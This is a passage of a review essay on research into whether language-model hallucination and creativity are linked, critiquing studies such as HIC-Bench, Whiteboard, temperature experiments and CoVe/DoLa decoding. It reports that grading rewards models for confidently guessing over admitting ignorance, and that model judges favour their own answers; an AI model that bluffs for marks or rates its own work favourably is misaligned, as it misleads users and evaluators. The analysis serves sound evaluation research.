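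A generator that covers half of a language can still miss large parts of it. For example, a recipe generator might cover half of all possible recipes and never produce a soup. *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2026) therefore measures coverage in every sufficiently large region of a language. When the strings lie along a line, the best coverage that can be guaranteed in these regions ranges from zero to one half, depending on the list of candidate languages. When the strings lie in a space of two or more dimensions, as the numerical representations inside language models do, there may be no best generator, because doing as well as possible for one candidate language can mean doing worse for another. A designer then has to decide which language to favour.

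Breadth is closer to creativity than Lee's entropy is, because only valid strings count towards it. The results support something like Altman's remark about forbidding a model to say anything uncertain, since a generator restricted to safe outputs leaves out valid strings as well as invalid ones. They do not support the idea that the errors themselves are useful. A generator designed for full coverage may also produce invalid strings, but these add nothing to its breadth. Breadth also does not measure quality, so a dull recipe counts as much as a brilliant one.

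Karpowicz (2025), in *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models*, derives another conflict that arises when a model combines information from its own parts. The paper treats these parts as bidders in an auction, each with some knowledge and competing to shape the answer. When they compete over the same fact, no way of combining them can meet four conditions at once: the parts report their knowledge truthfully, the combination adds no unearned confidence, every relevant part stays involved, and the answer is the best available.

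Suppose a model has information about trade talks between two countries but not about their outcome. It can invent an agreement, which gives a false but more satisfying answer, or honestly state that it has no information about the outcome. Karpowicz proves that under the stated conditions the combined answer will be more confident than its parts justify. An overconfident answer can still be true, so the proof does not show that the model must produce false statements.

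Similarly, a model asked for a new analogy must either decline or go beyond its evidence. Karpowicz treats the latter as a deliberate widening of what the model may say, "not as proof that all creativity is factual error". This is close to Tang and colleagues' idea of licensed novelty.

### Guessing for marks

The mathematical results so far concern what a model can learn from text. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues attribute hallucination partly to how developers grade models afterwards. They made this argument in the September 2025 paper from OpenAI and developed it in a version for *Nature*, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026).

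They extend the earlier theorem. A language model can be used to judge whether answers are valid by accepting those to which it assigns more than a certain probability. If the model is calibrated and possible errors far outnumber valid answers, the rate at which it generates errors is at least about twice the rate at which it misjudges answers. So the model will generate errors wherever valid and invalid statements are hard to tell apart. If 20% of the birthdays in the training data appear only once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. It should rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the data.

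Other errors arise because a model represents the problem badly. OpenAI researchers asked DeepSeek-V3 ten times how many Ds there are in "DEEPSEEK", and it answered 2 or 3 each time. This mistake, which doesn't seem creative, probably occurs because models process text as tokens rather than letters.

Later training reduces such errors, but most popular tests work against this by rewarding guesses. They give one point for a correct answer and none for either a wrong answer or an admission of ignorance. A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, while "I don't know" always scores zero, so a developer who wants a high score should prefer a model that always guesses. If a wrong answer loses $L$ points, guessing raises the expected score only when the chance of being right is above $L/(1+L)$. This threshold is 50% for a one-point penalty and 75% for a three-point penalty.

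Kalai and colleagues tested how scoring affects the case for a simple remedy, using 4,326 factual questions and four leading models from 2025. Each model answered a question twice and then judged whether its two answers agreed. If they did not, it declined to answer. Under ordinary scoring, the remedy made every model look worse. GPT-5's score, for example, fell from 0.49 to 0.42. With a penalty of one point for errors, the same answers raised GPT-5's score from 0.05 to 0.28. When the researchers stated the scoring rule in the question itself, the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried, including zero. (With no penalty, the models picked the better of their two answers instead of declining.)

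This explains why a model answers when it should decline, but not where the content of the answer comes from. In November 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three chatbots what "PGGB" stands for. ChatGPT offered "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", DeepSeek offered "Perfect Guard Group Buy", and Claude named an investment fund whose initials did not match. All three were wrong, although the first two would have been good answers to a request for a made-up meaning. Test scores encourage such inventions even on questions of fact.

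The incentive to guess therefore has little to do with creativity. A test of factual accuracy gives no credit for originality, and a request for a story has no single right answer to guess. Developers could remove the incentive and still want their models to invent freely on request. A model trained to avoid wrong answers might become overly cautious in brainstorming too, and Kalai and colleagues' experiment cannot rule this out because it used only factual questions. But their method of stating the penalty for errors would also suit brainstorming, since a user can tell the model that there is no penalty for ideas that fail.

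## Studies that rate the same answers for both

Researchers have to score both errors and creativity to find out whether caution makes a model less creative, preferably in the same answers. If the two scores come from different prompts, differences between the prompts can create an apparent link or hide a real one.

### Hallucinations that read like stories

Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, studied responses that earlier researchers had already labelled as hallucinated or truthful. They prefer the psychiatric word "confabulation", which describes how people fill gaps in their memory with a plausible story and no intention to deceive. They suspected that false responses would be more story-like than true ones. To measure this "narrativity", they trained a small language model on Reddit posts that experts had sorted into stories and non-stories. It gives any text a score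 between 0 and 1. The averages for three collections of dialogue were:

| Collection | Who wrote the responses | Hallucinated | Partly hallucinated | Truthful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithDial | People | 0.620 | 0.606 | 0.518 |
| BEGIN | People and older models | 0.658 | 0.612 | 0.561 |
| HaluEval | ChatGPT wrote the hallucinated ones | 0.655 | – | 0.638 |

Hallucinated responses had the highest average score in all three collections. The largest gap was in FaithDial, where people wrote all the responses, so it is evidence about people rather than about language models. In HaluEval, the only collection where a language model wrote every hallucinated response, the gap was 0.017, or about a tenth of a standard deviation. The top quarter of truthful responses in HaluEval started at a slightly higher score (0.768) than the top quarter of hallucinated ones (0.759).

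The labels may also account for some of the gap in FaithDial. Sui and colleagues counted every response without a hallucination label as truthful, including those labelled "generic" or "uncooperative". A reply such as "That sounds nice" contains no falsehood and no story, so it lowers the average for truthful responses but isn't evidence of how people report facts.

The abstract of *Confabulation* also states that hallucinated outputs are more coherent than truthful ones, and Tang and colleagues repeat this when they introduce their own study. The analysis behind this claim is indirect. Sui and colleagues used another program to score coherence and found that more story-like responses were more coherent across hallucinated and truthful responses together, but they did not compare the coherence of the two groups. Even if hallucinated responses are more story-like, they could still be less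 coherent than truthful ones. The link between story-likeness and coherence was also very weak, with a pseudo-R² of 0.004 on a scale where 1 is a perfect fit.

Narrativity also differs from creativity. A dull account of a delayed train is still a story, and someone can think of a brilliant new use for a brick without telling one. Sui and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say whether narrativity causes coherence, and that only experiments with people could show whether anyone benefits more from a story-like falsehood than from a plain fact. Their study supports a modest link between hallucination and storytelling, mostly in human writing.

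### What a looser prompt did in HIC-Bench

Yang and colleagues scored originality directly. They use "intelligent hallucinations" (IH) for answers that score well for originality, value and feasibility, whether or not they contain anything false. The term therefore means, in effect, good proposals. "Defective hallucinations" (DH) include off-topic answers as well as false ones. Each of the six models gave 1,000 answers under each of four prompts, and GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 judged them all.

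The strict prompt makes four demands. The answer has to be feasible under current science, propose something new while "avoiding unsupported speculation", be valuable to the field, and be logically rigorous. The looser prompt drops the demands for feasibility and rigour but keeps the other two, including the ban on speculation. Another version adds an instruction to think step by step to the strict prompt, and another adds a short reference text condensed from Wikipedia. The percentages of IH and DH were:

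| Prompt | Average of six models (IH / DH) | GPT-4o (IH / DH) | DeepSeek-R1 (IH / DH) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 15.3 / 3.5 | 9.6 / 1.3 | 52.6 / 1.2 |
| Strict, step by step | 15.5 / 2.4 | 9.3 / 0.4 | 52.6 / 0.6 |
| Strict, with reference text | 13.0 / 2.2 | 7.9 / 0.1 | 49.0 / 0.2 |
| Looser | 22.8 / 1.9 | 18.6 / 0.5 | 71.1 / 0.3 |

The looser prompt raised IH and lowered DH in all six models. The fall in DH for a single model involves few answers. GPT-4o, for example, went from 13 defective answers in 1,000 to 5. Across all six models, there were about 211 defective answers in 6,000 under the strict prompt and 112 under the looser one, a difference less likely to be due to chance. Yang and colleagues conclude that developers may be able to reduce defects without losing inventiveness, which is probably right for these tasks.

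It is less clear why removing demands should reduce defects. Yang and colleagues suggest that moderate constraints release a model's creative potential. A simpler explanation is that four demands are hard to satisfy in 70 tokens. A model that uses its answer to show that a scheme is practical may never propose one, as in the off-topic answer about working with local governments. Yang and colleagues do not report how often answers were off topic, so the improvement could largely be a drop in such answers.

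The looser prompt also lowered the average feasibility score in every model, from 3.86 to 3.73 for GPT-4o and from 3.75 to 3.57 for DeepSeek-R1. An answer needs a feasibility score of only 3 to count as IH, so a model's IH rate could still rise if its answers became more original but somewhat less practical.

Adding the reference text lowered both rates in all six models. Yang and colleagues interpret this as a trade-off between reliability and creativity. But the same prompt also told the models to rely mainly on that text and repeated that they must avoid speculation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of having the facts from the effect of being told to stick to them.

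Yang and colleagues also lowered the temperature from 1.0 to 0.4 under the strict prompt, leaving out DeepSeek-R1 because it has no temperature setting. Both rates fell in each of the other five models. Across the five models, IH fell from about 391 answers in 5,000 to 330, and DH from 199 to 153. This result fits the view that creativity and error rise and fall together, but the looser prompt moved the two rates in opposite directions in the same models.

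Combining the looser prompt with Yang and colleagues' automatic method of choosing examples gave the best results for GPT-4o, raising IH to 21.1% with DH at 0.3%. The method shows the model an answer that scored well with a judge, so some of the gain may come from the model learning what kind of answer that judge scores highly.

### A score that rewards saying nothing

Yang and colleagues combine the two rates in an Intelligent-Fidelity Score (IFS):

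$$\text{IFS} = w_1 \times \text{IH} + w_2 \times (1 - \text{DH} - \text{IH})$$

The term in brackets is the share of answers that are neither intelligent nor defective, and the weights add up to 1. With the usual weights of 0.6 and 0.4, GPT-4o under the strict prompt scores

$$0.6 \times 9.6 + 0.4 \times (100 - 1.3 - 9.6) = 5.76 + 35.64 = 41.4$$

Most of that comes from the 89.1% of answers that were unremarkable. A model that gave only unremarkable answers would score 40, ahead of GPT-4o-mini (38.58) and the smaller Qwen model (37.56), both of which had some good ideas. The score also hardly changed with temperature, because the formula's weights let a drop of one percentage point in DH make up for a drop of two points in IH, and in these models the two changes roughly cancelled out.

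For work that needs accuracy, Yang and colleagues reduce $w_1$ to 0.1. DeepSeek-R1 then scores about 47 and GPT-4o about 81, and they conclude that DeepSeek-R1 has difficulty maintaining precision. Yet DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest defective rate of the six models under the strict prompt, at 1.2%. Its score is low because the formula now deducts almost as much for an intelligent hallucination as for a defective one. The judges found almost nothing false in the intelligent hallucinations, so deducting that much for them does not make sense.

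### Can models judge invention?

All these rates depend on the judgement of two language models. To check it, expert reviewers scored 600 answers in one of the ten fields, artificial intelligence, all written under the strict prompt. The reviewers classified 13.0% of the answers (about 78) as intelligent hallucinations, and the models classified 14.8% (about 89). Yang and colleagues report a precision of 85.4%, which means that the reviewers agreed with about 76 of the models' 89. They give the recall, the share of the reviewers' 78 that the models also found, as 87.4%, but this is probably a misprint, since 76 of 78 is 97%. The models also found about 22 of the 25 answers that the reviewers classified as defective, and classified one answer as defective that the reviewers did not.

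The judges missed little but were somewhat generous, which matters less if they were equally generous to all answers. However, the comparison left out answers to the looser prompt, where the main gains appeared. Those answers were bolder, and judges might overrate them more if confident technical language raises their scores. The comparison also covered only one field. Yang and colleagues include reviewers' comments on a few answers from other fields, including the levitation road, but report no precision or recall for those fields. An absurd answer that sounds plausible may be harder to spot in quantum physics.

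Another problem is that GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 judged their own answers as well as their rivals'. Under the strict prompt, DeepSeek-R1, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o had the highest IH rates, in that order. Two of these were the judges, and DeepSeek-R1 comes from the same company as DeepSeek-V3. The three may have been the best models in the group, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that all eight models in a test on medical questions favoured their own answers, ranking them on average 1.22 places higher than the other judges did. Even models whose answers were among the weakest did this.

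The bias may extend to other models in the same family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026) tested models that handle both images and text, and found that most of the Qwen-based judges' scores for one another showed a preference for the family. It found relatively little self-preference in GPT-4o, which is somewhat reassuring for HIC-Bench. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that written scoring criteria, which HIC-Bench also uses, do not fully remove the bias. It persisted even among the texts most predictable to a judge, clearly in programming tasks but barely in health questions.

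Self-preference may depend on style or on knowing who the author is. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten models judge sets of story requirements chosen from a shared list, so that no model could recognise its own prose. Without labels, self-preference disappeared. With labels, the judges rated sets labelled as their own higher and other sets lower, regardless of who had chosen them. The HIC-Bench judges saw only the question and the answer, so labels could not bias them, but the style of the answers could still have done so.

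This bias could distort the ranking of models more than it distorts the measured effect of the looser prompt. A judge that gives higher scores to GPT-4o's style will probably do so under both prompts, so much of the bias cancels out when comparing GPT-4o's scores between them. The two Qwen models also improved, though by much less, and none of the judges were from the same family as them.

How closely models agree with people about creativity varies with the task. *Decoupled Analysis-Judging* (2026) describes work in which models scoring unusual uses for objects agreed with people at 0.49, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. People agreed with one another at only 0.39. *Breaking Homogeneity* (2026) found that another model judge came close to human agreement on the originality of such uses, but less close on usefulness and surprise. For stories, *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation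 of Creativity in Large Language Models* (2026) reports agreement on creativity of only 0.23. Research proposals are the most similar to the HIC-Bench answers. In *Reinforcing Agentic Creativity in Scientific Ideation with Night Science* (2026), GPT-5.1 agreed with human annotators about which of two proposals was more original in 43 of 60 cases, when guessing would give about 30.

A model's judgement of a single short proposal is therefore informative but noisy. Splitting the judgement into parts seems to help. *CREATE* (2026), a test in which models connect ideas through chains of associations, scores each chain separately for factuality, specificity and creativity. This gave more stable rankings than a model's overall judgement. HIC-Bench also uses separate scores, but the judge gives them all after reading the answer once, so a good overall impression can raise several together.

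### Seventy-nine models, eighty prompts

Tang and colleagues avoid model judges in their benchmark, Whiteboard, by writing prompts that state what a model may invent. In one story task, a character named Priya has to lead visitors out of a building. The fact sheet states that she remembers left and right by touch and that the marble floor has raised cracks. Her compass must stay broken. One model had her feel the cracks with her hands and use them as a map to the exit. The fact sheet doesn't mention this idea but supplies all its elements, so the idea is licensed novelty.

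In another story, Otto has to return a lost pouch of coins in thick fog. In one model's version, he can tell from the coins' weight that they came from a particular spice stall, whose owner then identifies the customer. The fact sheet allows Otto to identify coins by weight, but not to tell where they were spent, so Whiteboard counts this as unsupported.

The other tasks include finding unusual uses for objects, improvising with a fixed set of tools, working out the consequences of one impossible premise, proposing hypotheses from supplied evidence, writing code without the usual techniques, and drawing analogies. Programs score the answers. For example, they compare ideas with lists of common answers, check for tools outside the fixed set, and run code against hidden tests. Each of the 79 models, from 18 companies, answered the same 80 prompts once, which produced 6,229 usable answers.

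Using the same prompts for every model is important. Among the 58 models with a complete set of answers, differences between prompts accounted for 74.5% of the variation in imagination scores, and differences between models for only 0.41%. If each model had answered different prompts, chance differences between the prompts would have hidden any difference between the models. Even with the same prompts, Tang and colleagues could tell apart only 54 of 1,653 pairs of models, so Whiteboard is a poor way to choose the most imaginative model.

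Tang and colleagues then compared seven kinds of imagination with nine kinds of hallucination, for a total of 63 pairs. For each pair, they ranked the models on both traits and calculated how closely the rankings matched, from 1 for the same order to −1 for the reverse. They did this with three versions of the scores, which gave 189 tests. Twenty-three results survived corrections for the number of tests and for two other possible explanations, and 22 of those were negative. The strongest, −0.81, was between drawing good analogies and treating facts about one side of an analogy as true of the other.

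The 22 negative results come from only nine different pairs, because most of the pairs passed in more than one version. None of the nine involves unusual uses or improvising with tools, although the first of these closely resembles the Alternative Uses Test. For the sort of creativity that psychologists most often measure, then, Whiteboard doesn't establish a link with hallucination in either direction. (The one positive result linked good analogies with unsupported detail, at 0.27. Tang and colleagues dismiss it as an artifact of the threshold, though it passed the same tests as the others.)

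The overall pattern also held within individual prompts. Fifty-five prompts produced enough variation to calculate a separate correlation between imagination and hallucination for each. All 55 correlations were negative, with a median of −0.63, and 54 were statistically significant. The pattern held again when 43 of the models answered at a temperature of 0, which removes most of the randomness in word choice. The overall correlation strengthened from −0.33 to −0.72.

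### How much of the correlation comes from the scoring

The 55 results all come from the same models and scoring rules, so they are not independent confirmations. If the rules themselves make the two scores diverge, they will do so on every prompt.

Two of the three versions of the scores could have this effect. In the "gated" version, the program multiplies the imagination score by a number between 0 and 1 for how well the answer follows the prompt. A story in which Priya's compass suddenly works breaks one of the prompt's constraints, so its imagination score drops, and the same slip may also count as a hallucination. Tang and colleagues use separate signals for the two traits, but one mistake can still affect both.

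The "residual" version goes on to subtract some of the hallucination score from the imagination score:

$$I_{\text{residual}} = I_{\text{gated}} - \beta \bar{H}$$

Here $\bar{H}$ is the average hallucination score on the same kind of task and $\beta$ is a coefficient fixed in advance. Tang and colleagues adjust the hallucination scores in a similar way. They intend this to remove any mechanical link between the two scores, but a positive $\beta$ can create one. For example, if the two original scores were uncorrelated across models and varied by the same amount, and $\beta$ were 0.2 in both adjustments, the adjusted scores would have a correlation of about −0.38.

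The raw version, which has neither adjustment, still gives six negative results, including −0.60 between grounded storytelling and unsupported detail, but it is the least stable. Tang and colleagues tested stability by removing one company's models at a time. After each removal, at least 70% of the gated results and 86% of the residual results held, but in one case only 17% of the raw results did. They conclude that the raw version "carries no claim on its own".

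Even the raw results may provide little evidence about imagination in general. Tang and colleagues describe the traits in their strongest pairs as "a single operation read from two sides". For example, a good analogy between a heart and a pump transfers the idea of moving fluid but not the electric motor. A model that draws such analogies well will, almost by definition, make fewer false transfers, so the −0.81 is unsurprising.

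General ability could also explain the correlation, since a better model may be better at everything. The overall correlation was −0.41 after Tang and colleagues controlled for answer length and release date, but it shrank to −0.09 when they controlled for capability. They argue that this last control removes too much, because they estimated the capability of models without an outside rating from their other imagination scores. Holding capability constant therefore also removes some of the imagination they wanted to study. That's a fair point, and all 22 negative results passed the same control, but the size of the overall link is still very uncertain.

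Human ratings are the best independent check, and they give the claim only weak support. Two people rated 6,640 answers from 0 to 4 for imagination and for unsupported content, without knowing which model had written them. Their ratings matched Whiteboard's scores reasonably well, with correlations of 0.72 and 0.69, so the programs measure something that people recognise. Across models, however, the correlation between the human ratings for imagination and unsupported content was only −0.14 (95% confidence interval −0.37 to +0.11). Tang and colleagues suggest that a single five-point scale may be too coarse to show the pattern. That is possible, but so far only the programs' scores show a strong negative link.

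The raters also decided whether the task permitted the unsupported content they found. They accepted between 18.7% and 22.8% of each type of hallucination. Tang and colleagues correctly infer that no type is especially productive, so these categories don't help to predict which unsupported content people will accept. The result doesn't show that all unsupported content is worthless, since the raters accepted about a fifth of it.

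One printed example received the top score for both imagination and hallucination. The premise was that footsteps leave faint glowing marks for one minute, with no other magic allowed. A model suggested floors that make the glow more or less visible and security systems that detect it. Whiteboard marked this as a serious violation of logic, on the grounds that the premise does not allow machines that read the glow. But the prompt also kept the rest of physics normal, and cameras can detect light. The security system seems to follow sensibly from the premise, so this is a doubtful case of overlap. Even without a model judge, scoring depends on somebody's judgement about what the prompt allows.

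### Why the two benchmarks disagree less than they seem to

Yang and colleagues present hallucination as a source of creativity, while Tang and colleagues call imagination the "antidote" to hallucination. Much of this disagreement is about terminology. Tang and colleagues would normally count Yang and colleagues' intelligent hallucinations as imagination, and what they call hallucination is closer to the defective kind. In effect, both groups found that welcome novelty can increase while unwelcome output falls.

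The two benchmarks still measure different things, because they set different limits on invention. HIC-Bench judges check answers against what is scientifically possible, so a model may use any material or technique it knows about. In Whiteboard, the prompt usually sets the limits. If a Whiteboard prompt asked for a way to move vehicles using only rope, timber and wheels, the superconducting plates from the levitation road would count as a hallucination, even though superconductors are real. A story about glowing footsteps can earn full marks in Whiteboard but would fail as a transport proposal.

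Each benchmark also counts as hallucinations some failures that have nothing to do with truth. HIC-Bench includes off-topic answers, and Whiteboard includes format errors, as when a model wrote reasoning before its code and the program could no longer read the answer. Neither has a separate category for outputs that current evidence can't settle, which are the ones that interest Yan and colleagues. A HIC-Bench judge might consider a claim that levitation roads would cut congestion by a third either made up or promising. Whiteboard would count the claim as unsupported unless the prompt supplied evidence for it, even if it later turned out to be true.

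The studies also make different comparisons. The main HIC-Bench result comes from giving the same model different prompts. Tang and colleagues computed all their correlations across different models, each of which answered a prompt once, although they call their finding "a within-model regularity". They did not test whether a model's more imaginative answers contain fewer hallucinations than its less imaginative ones.

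In the HIC-Bench figures, the relationship between intelligent and defective hallucinations depends on whether one compares different models or the same model at different temperatures. Across the six models under the strict prompt, those with more intelligent hallucinations tended to have fewer defective ones, with a rank correlation of about −0.77. Six models are too few to prove much, but the direction matches Whiteboard. Within each of the five models that Yang and colleagues tested at two temperatures, both rates fell at the lower temperature. Switching to a better model may therefore produce more good ideas and fewer bad answers, while raising the temperature of the same model should produce more of both.

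## Experiments that change how a model generates

Yang and colleagues found slightly more good answers and slightly more bad ones at a higher temperature, but in some models temperature hardly affects the number of false statements. Researchers have also tried more drastic changes, such as making a model check its own draft or disabling parts of its network. These experiments compare a model with itself, so they avoid the main weakness of Whiteboard's negative correlations, which may arise because some models are better than others at everything.

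### Randomness is not hallucination

Fingscheidt, Blumenberg and Möller (2026) argue in *Engineering of Hallucination in Generative AI* that language models and video generators work well only if developers allow them some fantasy. Always picking the most probable token gives the lowest chance of predicting the next token wrongly, but developers rarely set models up this way. Besides raising the temperature, they can have the model sample from the *k* most probable tokens (top-k sampling), the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities reach a total such as 95% (top-p), or all tokens above a minimum probability (min-p).

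Fingscheidt and colleagues tested top-k sampling on a system that continues a video from a car's camera. With *k* set to 1, so the system always chose the most probable token, the picture froze after four frames, or one second. With *k* set to 500, the video showed a pedestrian leading a horse across the road and mounting it in the middle of the junction. They conclude that people and generative models are both most useful when they do not aim for zero error, "which means some form of random sampling, hallucination, or simply fantasy".

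The videos show that random sampling and hallucination are different, although that conclusion treats them as the same. The frozen video was wrong even though it involved no randomness, because traffic does not stop dead at a junction. The rider is unlikely but possible. A thin skyscraper that slid onto the horizon and turned into a pole was the only plainly impossible event, and it appeared in a longer video with *k* at 200.

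Their example with text is even less clear. They asked a small Llama model which river flows through Braunschweig; the correct answer is the Oker. With no minimum probability, the model answered "Ocker". With a minimum of 6% it named the Oste, and with 15% it named the Oder and then added that the Oder does not flow through Braunschweig. Fingscheidt and colleagues see a trend towards truthfulness in that last answer. But they report only one answer per setting, and the answer given with no minimum was the closest in spelling to the correct name.

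Making a model's output less random does not necessarily reduce errors. Suppose a model is choosing between a right and a wrong answer, and gives the right one a probability of 90% at a temperature of 1. Halving the temperature squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, so the right answer rises to about 99%. If the right answer starts at only 30%, halving the temperature lowers it to about 16%. A lower temperature makes the model more consistent, but whether that reduces errors depends on how often its most probable answer is right. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, similarly warns that a lower temperature cannot fix errors caused by missing, outdated or incorrect knowledge.

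On hard questions, the two effects seem to cancel out. *HalluHard* (2026) tests models in long conversations about law, medicine, research and programming. Outside programming, it counts a claim as a hallucination if the source the model cites does not exist or does not support the claim. Claude Opus 4.5's hallucination rate was 60.0% at a temperature of 0 and 59.6% at 1, while GLM-4.7's was 77.1% and 77.5%.

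Temperature matters little even when the model is given the facts. In *The Impact of Temperature on Extracting Information From Clinical Trial Publications*, GPT-4o was 98.3% accurate at a temperature of 0 and 98.1% accurate at 1.5. At 2.0, about 7% of its outputs were in the wrong format, but the rest were still 98.5% accurate. *Grounded Optimization* (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano rewrite personal documents. The average number of problems detected fell from 2.48 at a temperature of 0 to 1.80 at 1, but the results varied too much to show that the higher temperature helped.

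### How much novelty temperature adds

Developers often describe temperature as the setting that controls a model's creativity. *Is Temperature the Creativity Parameter of Large Language Models?* (Peeperkorn, Kouwenhoven and colleagues, 2024) tested this by giving Llama 2-Chat 70B the prompt "Write a story." at seven temperatures from almost 0 to 2. Thirty-six people rated 31 of the stories, judging each one's novelty against the story the model writes when it always picks the most probable token.

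Peeperkorn and colleagues found that raising a model's temperature by 1 increased the novelty of its stories by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale, so going from 0 to 2 would add about 0.6. Over the same range, the stories became about half a point harder to follow. Temperature had no clear effect on how well the sentences fitted together or on how typical the stories were of their kind. They used only one model and one prompt, and they limited the model to the 50 most probable tokens at each step, which may have weakened the effect.

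Temperature had a clearer effect on tests that only reward variety. In *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models*, Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4 take the Divergent Association Task 500 times at each of three temperatures. Its average score rose with temperature and reached 85.6 at a temperature of 1.5, higher than 72% of human scores. Higher temperatures also made GPT-4's film synopses and very short stories more varied in meaning, but not its haikus. In *Do Semantic Distance Tests Actually Predict Creativity in LLMs?* (2026), models ranked much the same on such word tests at temperatures from 1 to 2. Raising the temperature therefore cannot easily make up for using a lower-scoring model.

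When a test also requires quality, higher temperatures help only up to a point. *Measuring LLM Novelty As The Frontier Of Original And High-Quality Output* (2025) found that OLMo-7B used more word sequences absent from its training data as the temperature rose. A combined score for originality and quality rose at first and then fell, and the best temperature depended on the task. *How Creative Are Large Language Models in Generating Molecules?* (2026) reports a similar pattern in chemistry. Llama 3-8B's molecules became more varied with each temperature increase from 0.25 to 1.5, but at 1.25 and above noticeably more of them were invalid or failed to meet the requirements. *Automated Creativity Evaluation of Language Models Across Open-Ended Tasks* (2026), however, found no visible relationship between temperature and convergent creativity.

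Very high temperatures clearly damage a model's output, but an invalid molecule or an incoherent story is not a false statement.

### Three methods for reducing hallucination

*Does Less Hallucination Mean Less Creativity?* (Banerjee, Wangsajaya et al., 2025) tested three methods that reduce hallucination and found that they affected creativity differently. The researchers had expected all three to reduce creativity, as they should if hallucination and creativity depend on each other.

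Chain of Verification (CoVe) has the model check its own draft. Suppose a user asks for three composers who wrote operas about Orpheus, and the draft names Monteverdi, Gluck and Verdi. The model writes questions to test the draft, such as "Did Verdi write an opera about Orpheus?" It answers them, lists the corrections needed, and writes a final version that might replace Verdi with Offenbach.

Decoding by Contrasting Layers (DoLa) changes how the model chooses each token. A language model processes text through a stack of layers, 32 of them in Llama 8B, and normally only the last layer's output determines the token probabilities. A program can apply the same final step to an earlier layer to see what the model would have predicted at that point. At each token, DoLa selects the early layer whose predictions differ most from the last layer's, and scores each word $w$ by

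$$\log q_{\text{last}}(w) - \log q_{\text{early}}(w)$$

where $q$ is the probability that the layer gives to the word. Imagine that a model is naming the capital of Australia. The early layer gives Sydney 50% and Canberra 10%, and the last layer gives them 45% and 40%. Ordinary decoding favours Sydney. DoLa favours Canberra, because its probability has quadrupled while Sydney's has fallen slightly. To avoid promoting nonsense, DoLa ignores words that the last layer considers very unlikely.

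Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) searches a collection of documents and adds relevant passages to the prompt. Banerjee and colleagues used a collection of programming tutorials, code and documentation, and gave the model the three best matches.

Two benchmarks, NeoCoder and CS4, measured creativity. NeoCoder has 199 programming problems, each with about 30 human solutions, and up to five techniques are banned one after another. Its convergent score is the share of programs that pass every test without using a banned technique. Its divergent score is the share of techniques in a program that none of the human solutions used, so a program with four techniques, one of them new, scores 25%. CS4 consists of story-writing tasks with between 7 and 39 constraints. Its convergent score combines coherence with the share of constraints satisfied, and its divergent score measures how little the story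 repeats its word sequences.

The models were three sizes of Llama (1, 8 and 70 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network), Mistral 7B and Qwen-Coder 7B. Only the two smaller Llama models and Mistral took the story test. The changes in divergent creativity, as percentages of each model's usual score, were roughly:

| Method | Programming (NeoCoder) | Stories (CS4) |
|---|---|---|
| CoVe | Up to +12.5% for Llama 1B, +2% to +4% for Llama 8B and Qwen-Coder, −3% to +2% for Mistral | +5% to +8% for Llama, about +2% for Mistral |
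| DoLa | Mostly −2.5% to −0.5% | About −8% for Llama 1B, −3% to −2% for the others |
| RAG | −5% to +3%, with no consistent direction | Not tested |

No method changed convergent creativity much. Banerjee and colleagues suggest that CoVe's questions lead the model to explore more possibilities, but they did not test this. A second draft without fact-checking might have had the same effect. They also suspect that RAG made little difference because NeoCoder presents its problems as short narratives, which do not closely match programming tutorials.

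The divergent scores are also weak evidence of creativity. A program that doesn't work can still score well on NeoCoder's divergent measure, and a story made of random words would score almost perfectly for avoiding repetition. More importantly, Banerjee and colleagues report no hallucination rates for these runs. They relied on earlier evidence that the methods reduce hallucination, so their results don't show whether DoLa's small loss of divergent creativity came with fewer errors in these tasks, or whether CoVe achieved both goals.

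They nonetheless infer from the similar results across models that the link between creativity and hallucination is inherent in language models. But CoVe, a method for reducing hallucination, raised creativity, so reducing hallucination does not always reduce creativity. The results fit a simpler explanation, that each method has its own side effects.

To explain DoLa's side effect, Banerjee and colleagues trained linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to predict from a model's internal activity whether a program would score well for divergent creativity. The early layers generally gave the best predictions. Since DoLa subtracts an early layer's predictions, it may remove some of what makes the output varied. The researchers then strengthened the five layers that best predicted creativity and weakened the five worst. Divergent creativity rose in Llama and Qwen-Coder, and convergent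 creativity did not fall. Probes trained on Llama's programs did not help Qwen-Coder, so the useful layers seem to differ between models. Banerjee and colleagues do not report whether their modified method made the models less truthful.

### Answers taken from earlier layers

In *Shakespearean Sparks*, Zicong He, Boxuan Zhang and Lu Cheng measured creativity and error at each layer of four Llama models with 1 to 13 billion parameters. They used a technique that lets a model stop at an early layer and still write readable text. At every layer, the model answered each trivia question 50 times, and every question had at least three accepted answers.

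The three researchers define the hallucination score as the share of the 50 responses that were wrong, and the creativity score as the number of different correct answers. A model that gives the same correct answer every time scores 0% for hallucination and 1 for creativity. A model that gives ten wrong responses and three different correct answers among the other 40 scores 20% for hallucination and 3 for creativity.

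This definition rules out any overlap between hallucination and creativity, because a false answer can never count as creative. It is also a weak measure of novelty, since all the correct answers are already in the answer key. Some may even be different names for the same thing, such as "Kiel Canal" and "Nord-Ostsee-Kanal", which a program that groups answers by similarity could count as two.

When the researchers raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0, both scores rose in Llama 3-8B. They conclude that creativity comes with hallucination. In these models, random sampling probably produced more of the less likely answers, some right and some wrong. The contrast with *HalluHard* may come from the difficulty of the questions. Extra randomness can add errors on trivia questions that a model usually gets right, but it can add fewer when the model is already wrong most of the time.

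They also found that larger models scored higher on both measures, but they compared only four models, from several generations. In *HalluHard*, the larger versions of GPT-5 hallucinated less than the smaller ones.

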